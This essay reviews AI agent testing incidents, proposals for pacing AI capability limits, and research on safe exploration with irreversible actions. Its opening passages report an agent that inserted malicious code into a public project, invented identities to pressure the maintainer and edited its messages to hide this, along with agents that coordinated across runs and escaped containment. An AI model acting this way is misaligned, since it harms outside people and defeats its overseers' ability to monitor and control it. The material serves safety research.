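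Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its task, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made the task seem impossible to complete by legitimate means.

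The test was already a release for the people the agents approached. It also failed as a controlled stage, because the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and AISI did not notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but that would not have removed any malicious code that the maintainer had already accepted and others had installed. One agent had also left public messages offering to help other agents with the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts, so runs that AISI had meant to be separate trials were affecting one another.

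Open internet access made the exercise more realistic, since a human attacker would have it. But agents could have downloaded tools through a connection limited to approved sites, and AISI is now building such controls, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Testers can use a simulated network to find out whether a model can break into a computer. A simulation is less useful for learning how real people respond to deception, although testers could study that with volunteers.

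AISI acknowledges that it judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic found four cases in which an outside partner's tests accidentally connected its model Claude to the internet, after telling it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment. He thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

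### What the steps should measure

A regulator can count the fields planted with a crop, but has no obvious unit for measuring a step in AI capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

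OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ to the $n$ words that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen evenly among four words each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

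Anthropic's chief science officer replied a few days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, and pretraining loss doesn't measure the resulting gains.

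According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan illustrated the problem with four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that laws tied to the scale of pretraining would become less suitable as companies turned to other ways of improving their models.

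Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily evade a limit on loss by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would also track models' overall capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

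These additions come closer to measuring the harm that the steps are supposed to prevent. A model that predicts text slightly better may be no more dangerous, but one that can evade monitoring makes harm less likely to show before the next step. Kaplan's objections count against using loss as the only limit, but a low loss can still warn a developer that a model needs closer testing.

Better measures would not settle who enforces the limits. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify a starting level, who would check compliance, or a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". A developer that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to end such a pause early, even when it has the technical means to stop.

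## Machines that must act to learn what cannot be undone

A machine that learns by acting faces the planner's problem every time it tries something new. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its situation (its state), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. It gradually changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to get more reward. Like the oil company, it usually finds out what an action does only by taking it.

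### Why most guarantees assume that mistakes can be repaired

Researchers judge a learner by its regret, which is usually how much less reward it has earned than the best policy would have. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent can achieve this by trying everything often enough, if it can recover from any mistake. Researchers therefore usually assume that someone returns the agent to its starting point after each attempt, or that it can get from any state to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) object that the second assumption removes all real danger.

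Cohen and colleagues prove that without it, an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment must try everything again and again. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action nine times. In one possible world that matches everything it has seen so far, the tenth try brings the highest reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent must try again. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent. It escapes destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The proof assumes that the real world does not offer nearly the highest reward forever.

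Simulations show the same problem. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a robot arm learns to move objects to targets on a table. When nobody puts fallen objects back, the share of test runs that end with the object out of reach rises from 10 to 95 per cent as the targets move closer to the edge. With regular resets, the share stays at zero. Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in permanent failure. This is good evidence that irreversibility, not the difficulty of the task, caused the failures.

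If the chance of a fatal mistake on each step stays above some fixed positive level, the agent will eventually make one. To have any chance of surviving forever, it has to reduce the risk quickly. An agent whose risk is 1/4 on the first step, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on has an even chance of never making a fatal mistake. To do this, it needs a way to recognise fatal actions without taking them.

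### Two actions and no clue

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must make an irreversible choice between two actions, one that brings a high reward forever and one that brings a low reward forever. Whether the left or the right action is the good one depends on which of two possible worlds the agent is in, and it can observe nothing beforehand that distinguishes them.

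If the agent goes left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or less, so no method can guarantee better than even odds in both worlds. If the agent could also stay where it is for a modest reward, it could be safe in both worlds, but only by giving up the chance to succeed.

The agent has no evidence to work with, so more computing power would not help. The manager in the earlier one-try example could decide because she had a probability that the risky action was good. An agent that requires a guarantee in every possible world has no such probability, so it needs information from a source other than the two actions.

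### Starting with a cautious belief

Designers who know which actions are fatal can tell the agent. If they are unsure, they can give the agent a prior belief, but its safety will then depend on how accurate that prior is.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment with two options, one of which may be a trap with a high ordinary reward. Bayesian agents that started out wrongly believing the world was mostly safe chose the trap repeatedly and had high rates of catastrophe. The experiment compared them with an agent that guards against the worst case instead of committing to a single probability that the world is risky. This agent had substantially higher regret than the Bayesian agents when the world was fairly safe.

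A prior can also be so pessimistic that the agent never learns. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and could earn at most 1. If it believes that any change of policy is more likely than not to bring 0 forever, it expects less than 0.5 per step from a change. It therefore never changes policy and never finds out whether that belief was wrong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that such a "dogmatic prior" can keep an agent following any computable policy, as long as the agent does not expect very low reward from it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the result to agents that treat their own actions as evidence about which world they are in.

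Between these extremes, an agent can consider many theories of the world and refuse an action if any credible one predicts too much harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a condition under which this works. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 1 per cent and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance that the method fails, the agent can ignore a theory only if it is less than about 1/2,000 as likely as all the more probable theories together. Because any one of the remaining theories can rule out an action, the agent may refuse many harmless actions. Data also cannot settle every doubt, since a theory that predicts when harm occurs and one that predicts when people record harm can fit the same observations.

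An agent can use a prior to decide how to act while still ignorant. The prior doesn't make dependent learning independent unless it summarises evidence that someone else has collected.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor, such as a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot, can show the agent what to do in a situation it has never met. This turns dependent learning into independent learning for the agent, because it no longer has to try the dangerous actions. But the mentor's knowledge may have come from someone's earlier mistakes.

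Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with a cautious prior. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It hands control to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Past evidence cannot count against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and avoids the event. The probability that the agent itself is the first to cause the event is at most

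$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true model and $c$ is the prior probability of the disaster model divided by $w$. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.001, the designers need a $\beta$ of 99.99995 per cent to keep this below 5 per cent. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, but the calculations are impractical except with very simple models.

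Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution more simply. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore risks a great deal for little gain if it tries anything new. It hands control to a mentor when its prospects look poor, and also at random so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The number of steps on which it falls clearly behind the best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. However, the mentor's share of the actions shrinks slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in their theorem has the mentor choosing about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step, and about a quarter around the billionth.

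Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without Bayesian calculations. At each step, their agent either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It tries to maximise its chance of getting through all $T$ steps without a catastrophe, and learns only from the mentor's answers. They assume that a lesson from one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

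$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in $x$, and $L$ limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations $x$ and $x'$ get further apart.

This assumption is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps can still be almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent in the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the agent makes so many that one is almost sure to be catastrophic.

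They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent weights each candidate policy and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. Before taking an action that a candidate policy selects, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not. Learning the policy makes mistakes rare, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. As runs get longer, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor approaches zero.

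In the 2025 sequel, the agent must also earn reward in a world that is never reset, where its actions affect which situations it meets next. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's loss as the gap between its total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same start. If the agent falls into a trap, its loss therefore includes everything the mentor would have gone on to earn. They show that their method for avoiding catastrophe also makes the average loss per step approach zero.

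The number of questions depends heavily on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. It is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the first paper and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the sequel. The table gives these quantities for a million steps, without constants or logarithms, so it shows how the bounds grow but not how many questions a real system would need.

| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
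|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |
| 50 | 934,000 | 873,000 |

The 2025 bound on regret grows at the same rate as the number of questions the agent asks the mentor. With ten or more dimensions, the agent hardly becomes independent of the mentor within a million steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with recorded data, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation.

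### Holding back from unfamiliar cases

It may be impractical to give every machine a mentor. Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) considers an agent that can instead decline to act. In each round, it either abstains and gets 0 or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. The agent learns what committing earns only in the rounds when it commits.

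Liaw and Plaut describe each input as a point in space and measure how unfamiliar it is by its distance from a central point. They assume that committing is beneficial at the centre and that its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For a run of $T$ rounds, the agent draws a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the centre and divides it into small cubes. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits in each cube until the results there show that committing is harmful, then abstains in that cube from then on.

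Over a million rounds the radius is about 14. If $L$ is 1, the agent loses at most about 14 from a single mistake inside the region, which it can recover. Abstention therefore limits the agent to trials whose losses it can recover, but doesn't turn dependent learning into independent learning.

If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round is at most of order

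$$\frac{(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}}+P(\ln T),$$

where $P(r)$ is the chance that an input lies at least a distance $r$ from the centre. Both terms go to zero as runs get longer. The second is the price of abstaining outside the region. If $P(r)$ is $1/r$ for large $r$, the agent turns away about 7 per cent of inputs in a run of a million rounds and 5 per cent in a run of a billion, including any that would have paid.

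If every input is very unfamiliar, no method works, because one commitment could be disastrous and never committing could miss a gain in every round. The agent must also know $L$ and have a safe way to do nothing, which a driverless car in fast traffic may not have. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model a long enough run could make up for any single loss, so their guarantee does not cover a trap that the agent can never leave.

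### Estimating what can be undone

An agent may also be able to judge in advance whether it could reverse a step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns from the order of events in past behaviour. If one state appears only before another, the method treats the move from the first to the second as irreversible. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid irreversible states and to call for help if they entered one. The robot cannot recover a fallen object by itself, but a person can pick it up.

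A detector that judges reversibility from the order of events can err in both directions. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that a program trained on an agent's own behaviour may label a step irreversible just because the agent never happened to go back. Its method instead keeps a running estimate for each action in each state. Shaik and Venkataraman describe the opposite error. A recording of an object lying still on the floor, out of reach, looks the same forwards and backwards, so a detector that relies on order cannot distinguish it from an object resting safely on the table.

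Shaik and Venkataraman also tested existing methods, including the one from *Learning to Undo*, in a task where a strong force could trap the agent. Nearly all became trapped more often as the trap grew. The exception was a method that plans with a learned model of the world. It was sometimes trapped while exploring, but eventually learned to cross the danger zone at speed.

To label states correctly, Shaik and Venkataraman save a simulation, search for a way back, and restore the saved state. Because simulated mistakes do no lasting harm, this turns dependent learning into independent learning to the extent that the simulator matches reality. They describe the labels as a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels may overstate it because a search can miss a way back. They also report that predicting whether an agent can recover is easier than rescuing it, and that rescue works mainly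 when the agent can still avoid the trap.

Language-model agents, which edit files, send messages and change databases, face the same problem. Some simulate several steps before acting because, as *R-WoM* (2025) notes, many computer actions are irreversible or hard to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's stored information, which software can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which software can reverse only in part.

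*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into five classes of reversibility. An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Publishing a message is therefore irreversible even if the agent can delete it. In tests on disposable files, restoring a saved copy recovered the original text but erased edits that someone else had made since. An agent's ability to undo a step thus depends on what happens afterward as well as on the type of action.

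People can run such tests before giving an agent access to anything valuable, which again makes the learning independent. But the classification takes judgement. A reviewer, one of the two authors, mostly approved ratings suggested by AI, yet matched the draft class for only 75 of 148 tools and chose a stricter one for 67. Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs. The rules would have required a person's approval before all 29 of the harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. This would have added only nine requests across 1,209 harmless runs, bringing the total to about 1.6 per run. But all 11 extra detections came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

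Even a perfect estimate of reversibility would not solve the Heaven or Hell problem, because both actions there are irreversible. The agent would know that the choice matters, but not which action to take.

### How far to trust the safeguards

An agent that learns from a mentor can inherit the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of at least one over 10,000 steps is 63 per cent. An agent that matched the mentor perfectly would have no regret but the same 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this and suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

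It is also safer for the agent to ask mentors what they would do than to rely on them to veto bad plans. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor who cannot recognise the danger in a sequence of actions may still avoid it because it is complicated and unfamiliar. But if the agent has already reached a situation that no mentor would have entered, a mentor's answer may be little better than a guess.

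A more serious objection is that similar situations can differ greatly in danger. Plaut and colleagues consider a medical system that treats a 3 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3.1 mm one, although the risk of cancer might jump at 3 mm. They reply that a better description of the spots would not count these two as similar. But building that description requires knowing where the risk jumps. In the coastal aquifer, water levels just above and just below the critical one look almost identical until seawater enters. The mentor and abstention methods both assume that danger changes gradually, so they are least reliable near an unknown threshold.

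Lasting caution can also leave an agent ignorant of better options. Cohen and colleagues think an agent can reasonably stop exploring when the alternative is eventual destruction. A cautious agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses by coin toss between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better one. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that, with a limited number of states and hypotheses, an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The agent then remains ignorant only of actions that no mentor will try. These could include a new operation that would save more patients than the existing one.
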